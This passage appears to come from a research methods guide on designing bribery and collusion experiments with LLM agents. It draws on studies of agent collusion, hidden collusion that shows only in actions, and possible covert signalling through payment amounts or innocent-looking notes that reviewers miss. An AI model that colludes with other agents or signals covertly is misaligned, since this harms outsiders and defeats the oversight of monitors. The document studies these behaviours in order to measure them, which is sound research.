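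For agents, it is more useful to cross the wording with the exchange itself. In one version, the payment goes to the official personally and the favour harms outsiders. In the other, the firm pays a published fee to the treasury and the permission harms nobody. The harmless version does the job of the fair tools in Zeng and Rudzicz's experiment. Its loaded text should still contain the suspect words, for instance in a rule stating that the game does not allow bribes. Imagine that 100 games in each cell produce these refusals:

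| | Neutral wording | Loaded wording |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless fee | 0 | 25 |
| Bribe | 2 | 40 |

Under loaded wording, the model refuses 25 games when the payment is a harmless fee and 40 when it is a bribe, so the vocabulary probably causes most of the refusals in the bribery game. Replacing the fee with a bribe adds 15 refusals under loaded wording and 2 under neutral wording. If the model had refused no games with the fee and 40 with the bribe under loaded wording, it would be distinguishing between the two exchanges, at least when the text names them.

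The bribery rate needs the same four-way comparison, with bounds wherever moves are missing. Officials also need a fixed schedule of transfers, like the one for finding the smallest transfer an agent will accept. Otherwise loaded wording may reduce the briber's offers, and the official will grant fewer favours only because it receives less money.

The texts should differ only in the intended words, with the order and layout of the options held constant. This needs careful checking, since even the English version of Hennig-Schmidt and Geng's neutral instructions uses "the public official" for player B in one sentence. Agents also read text that human participants never saw, including the names of tools and of the fields in the answer form, and a field named "bribe_amount" would make the wording no longer neutral.

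## Controlling what the players can tell each other

The players in Bonn could not speak or write to each other. The briber's only message was the transfer, and the official could answer only by accepting or rejecting it and by choosing X or Y. Agent studies usually allow more communication. Baltaji and Varshney let members attach a note of up to 280 characters to each payment, and many agent systems also have shared files or message boards. Agents can use these channels to agree on a price or promise a favour, so a study that allows them measures the combined effects of money and talk.

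Talk can corrupt a decision even when no bribe is offered. Gneezy, Saccardo and van Veldhuizen (2025), in *An experimental investigation of lobbying and bribes*, tested this with 416 people in San Diego. A worker formed words from eight letters and deserved a bonus only for scoring 200 points or more. A referee judged the score and decided whether to award the bonus. Undeserved bonuses reduced what other winners in the session received. Depending on the condition, workers could offer the referee up to 5 dollars, chat with the referee, do both or do neither.

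Among workers who missed the threshold, 21.4% got the bonus without chat and 37.1% with it. The option to bribe hardly changed this share (28.4% without it, 30.0% with it), but referees became more likely to reward workers who paid than workers who had come close. When players could both chat and bribe, they used the chat to agree on the size of the bribe. Chat may have had some of its effect through honest persuasion, since workers could argue that a doubtful word should count.

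A bribery study with notes therefore also needs an arm with notes but no payments, which Baltaji and Varshney did not include.

### What counts as a channel

A channel is anything through which one player can convey information to another. A typical agent study has several:

| Channel | What it can convey | What it does to the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the transfer | the price, and anything else the briber expresses by varying it | the designer cannot remove it without removing the bribe |
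| Accepting or rejecting, and choosing X or Y | the official's answer | the briber learns what a transfer buys, so later offers depend on earlier answers |
| Notes | promises, requests, arguments | the official may respond to the words instead of the money |
| History in the prompt | earlier moves and earlier notes | old notes can affect play after the experimenter has stopped new ones |
| Shared files and public records | what other pairs paid and did | pairs influence one another and no longer count as separate observations |
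| Explanations and error messages that the software passes on | whatever they happen to contain | agents communicate in a way the designer did not plan |

Shared records are easy to overlook. Abbink and colleagues kept each pair's play hidden from the others partly because real bribery is secret. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) describes a pilot market in which five selling agents could chat and read a public record of past trades. After Cahyono deleted the sellers' memories and chat, they read the record and matched the old price for all ten remaining trading hours. No seller could gain by undercutting the others in this market, so the record may not be the only reason the price stayed the same. Still, deleting only the chat would not have isolated the sellers.

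To find unplanned channels, the designer can save the exact text each agent receives and trace every part of it to its origin, because anything that came from another player is a channel.

### Removing the notes leaves the amounts

Even without notes, the briber can choose among ten amounts. Information theory measures how much such a choice can convey in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A choice among *n* equally likely options carries log₂ *n* bits, so the transfers from 0 to 9 can carry

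log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits per round,

or almost 100 bits over 30 rounds. The official can send up to 2 bits back after a positive transfer, by accepting or rejecting it and then choosing X or Y.

The briber reaches the upper limit of 3.3 bits only by using all ten amounts equally often. A briber that offers 6 in 80% of rounds and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine amounts conveys at most about 1.4 bits per round. Much of this information is just the size of the bribe. The briber can still communicate through the amounts in an arm without notes, so researchers should not describe that arm as having no communication.

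Allowing fewer transfer amounts lowers the limit on how much information each transfer can carry. The limit is 2 bits if the allowed amounts are 0, 3, 6 and 9, and 1 bit if they are only 0 and 6. However, with fewer amounts the designer learns less about the price at which the official will sell the favour. A designer who multiplies all payoffs by ten should keep the transfers to multiples of ten, because allowing every whole number from 0 to 90 would raise the limit to 6.5 bits. If a script sets the transfers in advance, the official can still learn from them what it will earn, but it learns nothing about another agent's intentions.

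### Four arms for testing the notes

Four arms can measure what the notes contribute:

| Arm | What the official receives |
|---|---|
| Delivered | the note that its own briber wrote |
| Blanked | an empty note field |
| Swapped | a note that the briber in an unrelated pair wrote |
| Menu | one of a few fixed messages, chosen by its own briber |

In the first three arms, the briber always writes a note, and its prompt does not reveal whether the official will see it. This matters because writing a note can change the writer's next move. A fifth arm in which nobody writes would measure that effect.

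The swapped arm is needed because irrelevant text can also change what a model does. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), four small open-weight models played repeated two-player games, with or without a one-sentence message before each move. Averaged across models and games, agents changed their move between consecutive rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% with them. The researchers then went back to saved decisions and replaced only the latest message. For Qwen 2.5, the partner's real message lowered the expected rate of switching by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message, but unrelated text also lowered it by 7.4 points. When the researchers presented the same text as the partner's message, the rate rose by 8.2 points.

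*Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026) includes a similar check on multiple-choice questions. Giving a model another model's message about a different question changed between 4% and 30% of its answers, depending on the models and the test. Rerunning the original prompt changed none. So if officials grant more favours when notes are delivered than when they are blanked, the content of the notes may not be the reason.

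With the swapped arm, the designer can split the total effect into two parts:

delivered − blanked = (swapped − blanked) + (delivered − swapped)

The first part on the right is the effect of receiving any note, and the second is the effect of receiving the note written for this exchange. Suppose officials grant the favour in 60% of games with delivered notes, 50% with swapped notes and 30% with blanked ones. The notes then add 30 points, of which 20 come from receiving any note.

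Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, used this decomposition on models that pass each other internal numerical states instead of words. On one set of mathematics problems, messages raised a model's accuracy by 15.0 points, but messages about a different problem also raised it by 8.3. On another set, messages about a different problem lowered accuracy by 6.2 points and the right content restored 5.2, leaving a total effect of only −1.0 point. A bribery study could likewise find no total effect from notes even if their content has a large effect.

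Swapped notes should come from the same round and accompany transfers of the same amount. Otherwise a note that mentions 6 talers may arrive with a transfer of 2, and the official may react to the contradiction.

The designer also has to choose between replaying single decisions, which measures a message's immediate effect, and running whole games, which also includes everything that follows from it. The two methods can give very different results. For the model Granite 3.3, messages reduced switching by 73.5 points over whole games, but when Lorè and colleagues replayed saved decisions and removed only the latest message, the model's expected switching hardly changed. They suggest that earlier messages, or the agent's own, were responsible for the reduction.

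A menu of set messages limits what the players can say and makes their promises easy to check. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), each seller either stays silent or announces that it will be truthful, be deceptive, or sell at a loss to attract buyers. The researchers record both the announcement and what the seller then does. In a bribery game, the menu could contain silence, a greeting, a promise to pay again after Y, and a statement that the payment has no conditions. A choice among these four options carries at most 2 bits. The menu leaves out a direct request for the favour because an obliging model might grant it regardless of the payment. However, a menu can suggest a bargain the briber would not have thought of.

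### Talking about collusion and acting on it

A note that proposes a corrupt deal does not show that the deal took place. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured talk and action separately. Its agents worked in teams to maximise the team's total score on tasks such as sharing out software jobs or scheduling hospital patients. The researchers gave two agents in a team a private channel and compared the results with those of teams that had only a public one.

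The researchers measured talk by having GPT-5.4 rate the messages for collusion from 0 to 5, and action by calculating regret. Each agent's regret is how much more it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The pair's advantage is the other agents' average regret minus the pair's average regret. A positive figure means the pair came closer to its best available result than the others did.

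Nakamura and colleagues distinguish direct collusion, which appears in both measures, from hidden collusion, which appears only in the actions. They also found "collusion on paper", in which agents plan to collude but often do not carry out the plan.

Across 19 models that were not told to collude, the private channel raised the rating of the messages by 0.51 points (95% interval 0.35 to 0.71). The pair's advantage rose by an average of 0.31 (−0.52 to 1.19), so the change in their actions could easily be due to chance. Advantage rose in eleven of the models, which is about what chance alone would produce. When the researchers ran GPT-4.1-mini 50 times, its advantage rose by 2.18 (0.07 to 4.30), but they had picked this model because of its high result in the first test.

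On one of the three scales used to rate the messages, a score of 2 means "mild coordination that could be normal cooperation", so a rise of half a point may largely reflect ordinary planning. A private channel also gives the pair more room to communicate, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of this extra room from the effect of secrecy. A bribery study could separate the two by adding an arm with a second public channel of the same length.

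Researchers also need a stricter rule for deciding which notes are corrupt. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) counts a message between shopkeeping agents as explicit collusion only if it proposes or accepts specific terms for what the agents sell to customers and would harm outsiders. Sharing supplier contacts does not count. In a bribery game, a note could count as corrupt only if it links the payment to the favour and the favour harms someone outside the exchange.

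In this game, an agent may have an additional reason for not doing what it said it would. An official that promises Y, accepts 6 talers and then chooses X may have decided against the deal, or it may have cheated the briber, as the theory predicts a selfish official will. The number of promises would therefore overstate the number of favours, but a researcher who counted only favours would miss the attempted deals.

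### What happened when the channel closed

Cahyono's main experiment shows how to close a channel after collusion has begun, and why the result can be hard to interpret. It uses the game from *Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026). Two agents check computer code and then accept or reject each other's work. They score when their verdicts match the true quality of the work, so accepting usually earns points. The rules allow an agent to accept only if the other has sent its complete log, but each log is at least 2,000 characters long and each message can hold only 200. An episode is collusive if both agents accept anyway.

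Cahyono saved the pairs' histories once they had colluded twice and resumed each history under different conditions. In one exploratory arm, no messages, logs or summaries reached either agent. This arm used ten histories of the model GPT-6-Luna, with three episodes and two verdicts per episode, which makes 60 verdicts in each row:

| Agents' history | Accepted with the channel closed |
|---|---|
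| Saved after the pair had colluded | 4 of 60 |
| Cut before the pair first colluded | 6 of 60 |
| Memory wiped | 1 of 60 |

In a related arm with the channel open, the agents that had colluded accepted 50 of 60 verdicts. Without messages, acceptance almost disappeared, and agents that had colluded accepted no more often than those that had not yet colluded. The differences between the rows are too small to interpret.

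Removing the messages also removed the only evidence about the other agent's work, which gave an agent a good reason to reject. The drop from 50 to 4 therefore does not show that the agents had used the messages to coordinate. The Bonn game avoids this problem because the official can see the transfer and the payoffs without a note. Blanking the notes removes promises and arguments, but no information that the official needs to choose.

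Old messages can matter as much as new ones. In another arm, Cahyono stopped the rewards without telling the agents and deleted only their past chat. Collusion fell from 78% of episodes to none in GPT-6-Luna and from 100% to 45% in Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, but stayed at 100% in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A designer who blanks the notes from round 10 onward therefore has to decide whether to keep the notes from rounds 1 to 9 in the prompt.

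### How much history the agents see

Shi and colleagues found collusion in 94% of their runs across ten models. Baltaji and Varshney cite their finding that a shorter visible history reduces collusion, and a small test by Cahyono fits it. After the rewards stopped in Cahyono's test, five GPT-6-Luna pairs that could see their full history colluded in 72% of the next five episodes and 72% of the five after that. Pairs that could see only the last five episodes colluded in 24% and then 0%, and pairs that could see only the last two never colluded.

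Cahyono concludes that memory of the rewarded episodes kept the collusion going. A bribery game might turn out differently, because the payoffs that make the deal attractive stay in the prompt no matter how little history the agent sees.

A corrupt deal is a form of cooperation between briber and official, and showing players less history does not always reduce cooperation. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in four repeated games of up to 500 rounds. Longer histories lowered cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In a trust game, Gemma-3-12B cooperated 51.2% of the time when shown the last two rounds and 9.5% when shown the last 80. With no history, models hardly cooperated in this game.

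A bribery study should therefore compare several history lengths, such as none, two rounds, five rounds and the full history. A longer history also makes the prompt longer, which could itself affect the model. To check for this, Liu and colleagues replaced the real history with invented cooperative rounds and kept the prompt the same length. Cooperation recovered substantially, so the content of the history mattered, not only its length.

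### When the notes look innocent

Suppose that most pairs settle on a transfer of 6 followed by Y, while their notes contain nothing but greetings. It would be tempting to conclude that the agents are signalling covertly, but there are simpler explanations to check first:

| Possible explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| Both agents worked out the same deal from the payoffs | change the payoffs and see whether the deal changes with them |
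| Each agent learned from the other's earlier moves | assign new partners every round and remove the history |
| Both agents run on the same model and tend to choose alike | pair different models |
| The layout of the prompt favours one choice | vary the order and labels of the options |
| The reviewers overlooked an ordinary proposal | have people reread a sample of notes without seeing the outcome |
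| The notes convey something that readers do not recognise | swap notes between pairs with the same transfers and histories |

The people in Bonn reached such deals without any notes, so regular deals are weak evidence of hidden messages. They are even weaker evidence when the players are models with shared training. Cahyono cites Aharon and colleagues, who found that when models cannot communicate, those from the same family are more likely to make the same choice.

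Pairing different models is a useful but inconclusive check. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that differences between pricing agents generally weakened collusion, but that differences in model size could strengthen it, because the larger model held a high price and the smaller one followed.

Swapping the notes is the most direct test. If officials grant fewer favours when they receive equally innocent notes from other pairs, the original notes influenced them in a way the reviewers missed. This still would not prove that the agents had hidden anything, since the notes might differ in politeness or refer to an earlier round. To show that the agents communicated, the experimenter would also need to find that the notes vary with something about the briber, such as what it does next, and that the official's choices change with the notes. Zhang and Emu call these findings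 positive signalling and positive listening. Neither would show that the agents meant to conceal the message.

If swapping the notes makes no difference, they probably had little influence, but a small study cannot rule out that they mattered. With 100 independent games in each arm and favours in about 60% of them, the 95% interval for the difference extends about 14 percentage points in either direction.

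## Choosing the other player and what the model is told about it

A model playing the official that receives 6 talers may be dealing with a person, another company's model, a copy of itself or a list of moves in a file. Its prompt may describe that player accurately, falsely or not at all. The designer therefore has to choose the other player and, separately, what to tell the model about it. Many studies change both at once or change only the description, which leaves it unclear whether the model reacted to the other player's moves or to its own assumptions about that player.

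### Four kinds of counterpart

| Counterpart | What the study can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human | how a person and an agent deal with each other | slow and expensive, so few games |
| Another model | how two particular models deal with each other | the result may change with a different second model |
| Copy of the same model | what happens when one model fills both roles | both players share the same tendencies |
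| Scripted player | how the agent responds to moves that the experimenter chose | no evidence of what a real counterpart would do |

Scripting the other player gives the experimenter the most control. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) took existing records of 411 people playing long games of rock-paper-scissors against scripted bots. They then had four models play the same 15 bots, with the same payoffs and with prompts based on the people's instructions, so the opponents could not explain any differences in play. The strongest models won more often than the people, apparently because they kept track of more complicated patterns in the bots' moves. A capable model playing the official could likewise notice that a scripted briber pays whatever the official does, and conclude that it loses nothing by refusing the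 favour.

A study should name the model that plays the other side, and preferably use several, because models can differ widely in how often they cooperate. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), 25 models played the same ten-round prisoner's dilemma from the same prompt. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%. An agent that seems trusting with one of these partners might seem cautious with the other.

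A model asked to play a person is a cheap but poor substitute for a human player. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared five small open models with human data and found that every model's cooperation rate differed from the human rate. It is better to use moves that people made in an earlier experiment.

### When two copies agree

A copy of the model being tested is the easiest counterpart to set up, and it suits questions about an organisation that runs one model in every role. But agreement between copies is hard to interpret, because they often agree without having made a deal.

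Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured this tendency by asking people and 16 models open questions, such as to name a city. Some had no reason to match anyone else's answer, some were rewarded for matching, and some were rewarded for differing. Even without a reward for matching, every model agreed with a separate run of itself substantially more often than people agreed with each other. When matching was rewarded, copies of the same model agreed 72% of the time and people 31%. When differing was rewarded, copies still agreed 27% of the time and people 4%. Pairing different models reduced the agreement but did not remove it. So if a briber sends 6 talers and its copy grants the favour, each may have picked the equal split independently.

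A model that knows it faces a copy may also cooperate for a reason unrelated to trust. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar the other player was to them, from 0% to 100%, before a single-round prisoner's dilemma. Six models always betrayed the other player at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini betrayed at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when the stated similarity was 80%, and was zero when the stated similarity was 100%.

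The calculation behind this kind of cooperation can be purely selfish. Suppose that mutual cooperation pays each player 30, mutual betrayal pays 17, and a player who cooperates alone gets 0. A player who expects both to betray considers cooperating instead. If it believes that the other player would make the same switch with probability *b*, and would otherwise still betray, its expected payoff from cooperating is

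30*b* + 0(1 − *b*) = 30*b*,

which exceeds 17 when *b* is above about 0.57. Ordinary game theory sets *b* to zero, because one player's choice does not cause the other's. Kundu and colleagues found arguments about shared decisions in up to 96% of the models' written reasoning at high similarity, usually together with concern for the model's own payoff and rarely with concern for joint welfare.

The two players in the bribery game have different choices, so the official cannot simply mirror the briber. A briber playing against a copy of itself can still try to predict what it would do as the official and set its offer accordingly. A deal reached this way would depend on accurate self-prediction and should not be described as trust or reciprocity.

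Self-play also leaves gaps in the data. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) reports that single-model groups with no manager and no communication cooperated at rates from 0% for Qwen to 100% for Claude. Groups at either extreme provide no data on how their members would respond to the opposite behaviour. Baltaji and Varshney's single-model groups have the same problem, since Claude Haiku 5.5 members hardly ever paid their leaders. The few offers are hard to summarise because the accounts of how leaders responded conflict. For games with disclosure and a scripted free rider, Baltaji and Varshney write in one place that leaders told to put the group first fined paying members more heavily, and in another that these leaders were lenient toward paying members.

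Their scripted free rider supplies the missing bribes, but never offers more than 1 point at a time. A fixed schedule of offers, as in the contamination check, would also show how leaders respond to larger bribes.

### Offers to people and offers to machines

The description of the other player can by itself change what a model offers. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, a University of Chicago working paper, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) asked six models to propose a split of 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 dollars in the ultimatum game. The model acted either for itself or as adviser to a person, and the prompt described the responder as either a person or another AI. They ran each combination 50 times, each time in a fresh conversation. No responder existed, so any difference in offers between the two descriptions came from the model's own expectations or preferences.

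They also estimated how much of the proposer's attainable payoff each model gave up. They assumed that a person would reject anything below 25% of the total, and that an AI responder would reject anything below the minimum that the same model had named when asked to play that role. An offer below the minimum counts as a total loss. The table gives the main results, with the AI responder first in the last two columns.

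| Model | Change in share offered to a person rather than an AI, in points | Payoff given up, acting for itself | Payoff given up, advising a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 32B | +27.2 | no comparison | 100% → 31% |
| Gemma 3 27B | −23.6 | 65% → 80% | 86% → 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | +6.8 | 8% → 60% | 96% → 92% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +12.9 | 47% → 77% | no comparison |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.8 | 96% → 97% | 50% → 83% |
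| Mistral 7B | +6.6 | 11% → 65% | 45% → 58% |

In seven of the ten comparisons, models gave up clearly more money when the responder was human. Araujo and Uhlig suggest that training models to be helpful and polite may have over-corrected them. Their figures support this only in part, because a proposer can also lose money by offering too little. Gemma offered people less than it offered AIs and still gave up more, since many of its offers to people fell below the assumed acceptance threshold of 25%. GPT-5 mini, acting for itself, offered an average of about 7% to an AI and about 18% to a person, which is more generous but would still often be rejected. If the assumed threshold for people had been lower, both models would have appeared to lose much less.

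The offers do not depend on that assumption, and they are more useful for designing a bribery study. Four models offered people more, one offered them much less, and one hardly changed, so a designer cannot correct for the description afterwards by adding or subtracting the same amount for every model. Offers also depended on whom the model was acting for. Llama 3.3 offered on average about 70 percentage points less when advising a person than when playing for itself.

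Most of these models are small by current standards. The games also differ, because a briber wants a favour that harms someone, while a proposer in the ultimatum game wants the other side to accept a division of money that harms nobody. A model might therefore be generous to people in the ultimatum game but reluctant to corrupt them in a bribery game.

### Names and labels

Even a label with no useful meaning can change how agents treat each other. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents from up to five model families in two voting games. In one, the group had to give at least 75% of its votes to a single leader within 20 rounds. In the other, it had to agree repeatedly on a member to remove. The group succeeded or failed together, and no agent could gain by supporting its own family.

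Some groups saw no labels, some saw each agent's true model family, and some saw family names that the experimenters had shuffled. When labels were visible, agents tended to adopt the votes of peers who shared their label, and the group divided into factions. This happened in all 24 experiments with true or shuffled family names and in none of the 12 without labels. When the names were shuffled, factions formed mostly by stated family rather than real family. Replacing the names with colours also produced factions, so the reputation of particular companies cannot fully explain them.

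Groups with true labels took 30% more rounds on average and generated 55% more text, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding model identities from agents that must work together. This advice could backfire in a bribery game, where cooperation between briber and official harms outsiders. A label that makes the two less cooperative might reduce corruption, while one that marks them as members of the same model family might increase it. However, two players can't form factions, and the size of the effect in a two-player exchange is unknown.

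The effect of a label also depends on the rest of the prompt. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had pairs of different models play a 20-round public goods game in which each could contribute up to 10 points a round. They told each model either that it was playing "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it was playing itself. When both players were instructed to maximise their own payoff, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 each contributed about 3 points more if told they were playing themselves. When both were instructed to put collective welfare first, they contributed less if told this.

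A second version reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the partner's name every round and no longer asked for reasoning. The largest average difference for any model fell from 4.2 points to 1.3. In a third experiment, four real copies played together, and Sonnet 4 with the collective instruction contributed up to 2.5 points more when told the truth about its partners. The false description had lowered the same model's contributions under similar instructions, although the number of players also differed.

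### How people treat an AI partner

People may also behave differently toward an agent than toward another person, which makes mixed pairs harder to predict from human pairs or agent pairs. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reviews several 2025 studies in which people cooperated less once they knew their partner was an AI. It also cites earlier work by Karpus and colleagues, whose participants expected an AI to be as cooperative as a person but exploited it more and felt less guilt about it. If this carries over to bribery, a human official who receives a transfer from an agent may be more willing to keep the money and refuse the favour.

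Their own experiment suggests the opposite when the players can talk. They had 234 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against GPT-5.2 or another person, and told them truthfully which it was. Without chat, participants cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds. This rose to 84% with a single chat before the first round and 85% with a chat before every round. With chat before every round, participants cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with a person, a difference at the edge of statistical significance.

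Participants also used different strategies with the AI. An estimated 40% used tit-for-tat, copying their partner's last move, when playing another person, but none did when playing the AI. Unconditional cooperation was more common with the AI, at an estimated 40% compared with 15% with a person. A human briber who cooperated unconditionally might keep paying an agent in the official's role after a refusal. The measure *R* from the Bonn game, which compares transfers after favours with transfers after refusals, would then fall toward zero. The estimates are uncertain because cooperation rarely broke down, so the two strategies would seldom have led to different moves.

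The comparison between partners has other weaknesses. Participants had 120 seconds to chat with the AI but 40 seconds with a person, and the two conditions took place at different universities. GPT-5.2 also opened with cooperation in at least nine of ten games, so people may have been responding to its behaviour as much as to its identity. The game also had no bribe or victim. A bribery study with mixed pairs should probably include versions with and without notes, since the human results differ so much between them.

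### A layout that separates moves from descriptions

In a single round without notes, a transfer of 6 talers looks the same to the official whether a person or a model sent it, so the briber's actual identity can affect the official only through the amount. The experimenter can therefore measure how the official responds to each amount under each description of the briber, then combine these responses with the amounts that people and models actually send.

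Suppose that the briber may send 0, 3, 6 or 9 talers. In an earlier human experiment, people sent these amounts in 20%, 20%, 50% and 10% of games. A briber agent, playing the same game, sends them in 60%, 30%, 10% and none. The official agent then faces every amount many times, and these are its invented favour rates:

| Transfer | Official told the briber is a person | Official told the briber is an AI |
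|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 30% | 20% |
| 6 | 60% | 50% |
| 9 | 80% | 70% |

If the official believes that it faces a person and receives the human transfers, it grants the favour in

0.2 × 0% + 0.2 × 30% + 0.5 × 60% + 0.1 × 80% = 44%

of games. The same calculation fills the other three cells:

| Source of the transfers | Told it is a person | Told it is an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded human moves | 44% | 36% |
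| Briber agent | 15% | 11% |

Most of the gap between 44% for human bribers and 11% for agents, when both are described truthfully, comes from the larger human transfers. Changing only the description makes a difference of 8 points with the human transfers and 4 points with the agent's. A designer who used only true descriptions would miss this and might conclude that the official strongly prefers human bribers. The designer can add rows for another model or a copy, and columns for "a copy of yourself" and for no description.

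Many of these descriptions can be true. Both people and the briber agent sometimes sent 6 talers, so the experimenter can select a real transfer of 6 from each and label both correctly. Only amounts that one source never sent, such as 9 talers from the agent in this example, would need a false label, and the experimenter can leave those out of the direct comparison. The prompt should also make clear that the transfer comes from an earlier game, and whether the person who made it will still gain from a favour.

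Recorded moves work less well over 30 rounds because they cannot respond to what the new official does. A person who sent 6 in round 10 may have done so because the original official had just granted a favour. One solution is to show the agent the complete human record up to round 10, ask for a single decision and stop. This measures the agent's response to a real human history, but not how the relationship would have continued. The people in the records also thought they were bribing other people, and they might have offered an AI different amounts. A few live games with participants who are told they are playing an AI can test this.

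### Descriptions that the model may not believe

A model may disbelieve a false description without the experimenter noticing. Long and Teplica found remarks in Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning that suggested it was suspicious of being told repeatedly that it was playing itself. In one game it counted the reminders for seven rounds in a row, and elsewhere it inferred that a human had restated the rules to make it reconsider its strategy. Such remarks were rare, with 53 mentions of a "human" in 35 of 18,000 rounds, and most concerned the purpose of the reminders more than the partner's identity. But a model can have doubts that do not appear in its written reasoning.

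If the model doesn't believe the description of the other player, the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the player's identity has no effect. After the game, and outside the players' conversation, the experimenter can ask the model how likely it is that the other player was a person. The answer is imperfect evidence, but if it barely differs between the arms, the descriptions probably did not create the intended beliefs. The prompt should state the identity once, in the same place and with the same number of words in every arm.

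A model's belief about the other player does not always change its behaviour, either. Ballestero and colleagues told models that they faced an identical copy or "another person". The models wrote a good deal about the other player's identity, but their rate of agreement hardly changed.

Deception about the other player's identity is most clearly an ethical problem when a real person is involved. People who believe they are bribing another participant haven't agreed to play with software, and people who believe they are playing with software could end up exploiting a real person. It is unsettled whether anyone can wrong a model by lying to it, but honesty also has a practical benefit, because later models may train on papers that report false descriptions and then have reason to doubt true ones. In arms that don't test the effect of identity, experimenters can truthfully write "the other player",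 though the model will probably guess who or what that is.

### Who the outsiders are

Experimenters can also vary the identity of the people or agents who lose from the favour, independently of the briber's. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, divided 64 agents into two arbitrary groups. In each trial, an agent chose one of 13 ways to share points between two recipients, where giving more to one left less for the other. When only one recipient belonged to the agent's own group, the agents favoured that group. This preference disappeared under all three payoff schemes when the experimenters described the other group as entirely human, but it could return when the agents were unsure whether the others were really human.

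An official agent might therefore refuse a bribe if it believes the outsiders who would be harmed are people, but accept it if they are other agents. A study that describes every player as human in one arm and every player as an AI in the other cannot separate this effect from any effect of the briber's identity. Suppose the official grants the favour in 30% of games when the outsiders are described as people and 50% when they are described as AIs, whoever the briber is. The two arms would differ by 20 points, and a reader could easily attribute the difference to the briber. Adding two arms, one with a human briber and AI outsiders and one with an AI briber and human outsiders, would show that the briber's identity made no difference.

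The loss has to stay the same across these four arms. If human outsiders lose money and AI outsiders lose points, the official may be reacting to the money. The simplest solution is to have everyone in this comparison lose points with no cash value and to test a real loss, such as a deduction from a charity, in a separate arm.

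## Telling reciprocity from instruction-following

An agent playing the official receives a transfer of 6 talers and chooses Y, which costs it 6 talers and gives the briber 20. A person who did this in Bonn was probably repaying the briber, investing in later payments, or both. The agent may instead have granted the favour simply because the briber asked for it in a note. Developers train language models to follow written instructions, and the agent receives both its prompt and the briber's note as text.

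How to prevent such favours depends on why the official grants them. Blocking payments would stop an official that sells favours or repays gifts, but not one that grants favours on request.

### Rival explanations for one favour

Four explanations make different predictions once the experimenter varies the payment, the request, the prompt and the number of rounds left:

| Explanation | Prediction that separates it |
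|---|---|
| The official returns generosity | It grants the favour more often after a transfer that the briber chose than after the same amount from a random draw, even if nobody asks and no rounds remain |
| It obeys a request from the briber | It grants the favour when asked, even without a payment |
| It obeys a prompt to maximise its earnings | It chooses X whenever Y cannot bring later income, and its choices change when the experimenter removes the goal |
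| It expects further payments | It grants the favour while later rounds remain and stops in the last one |

The last two overlap because an official that tries to maximise its earnings will grant favours if it expects them to attract payments. Removing the goal from the prompt shows whether the official seeks further payments without being told to.

An official may also simply prefer equal payoffs. After it accepts a transfer of *t* talers, the gap between the two players' payoffs is

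under X: (36 + 3*t*) − (34 − *t*) = 2 + 4*t*

under Y: |(54 − *t*) − (30 + 3*t*)| = |24 − 4*t*|.

At a transfer of 2, the gap is 10 under X and 16 under Y. At 3 it is 14 under X and 12 under Y, and at 6 it is 26 under X and 0 under Y. An official that always picked the more equal outcome would therefore choose X after transfers of 1 or 2 and Y after larger ones. This looks like repaying generous bribers, and it resembles what officials did in Bonn. Varying the transfer can't separate reciprocity from a preference for equality, so the designer needs a comparison that keeps the payoffs the same but removes the briber's generosity.

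### The same payoffs without a gift

Cox (2004), in *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, made this comparison with students at the University of Arizona. He started from the investment game, in which two people each have 10 dollars. The first can send any whole-dollar amount to the second, and the experimenter triples it. The second decides how much to send back. Earlier researchers had treated the money sent as evidence of trust and the money returned as evidence of reciprocity. Cox pointed out that people might send or return money because they cared about the other person's income or disliked inequality.

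He therefore ran three games with different participants:

1. In the ordinary investment game, first movers sent an average of 5.97 dollars and second movers returned 4.94.
2. In another game, second movers could not return anything, so a first mover had no reason to trust them to. First movers still sent 3.63 dollars.
3. In the remaining game, first movers made no choice. Cox gave each pair the amounts that a pair in the ordinary game had held after the first move, without telling the participants where the amounts came from. Second movers gave 2.06 dollars, although they had no generous act to repay.

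By Cox's measure, reciprocity accounts for $2.88 of the $4.94 that second movers returned in the ordinary game. The other $2.06 can be explained without reciprocity.

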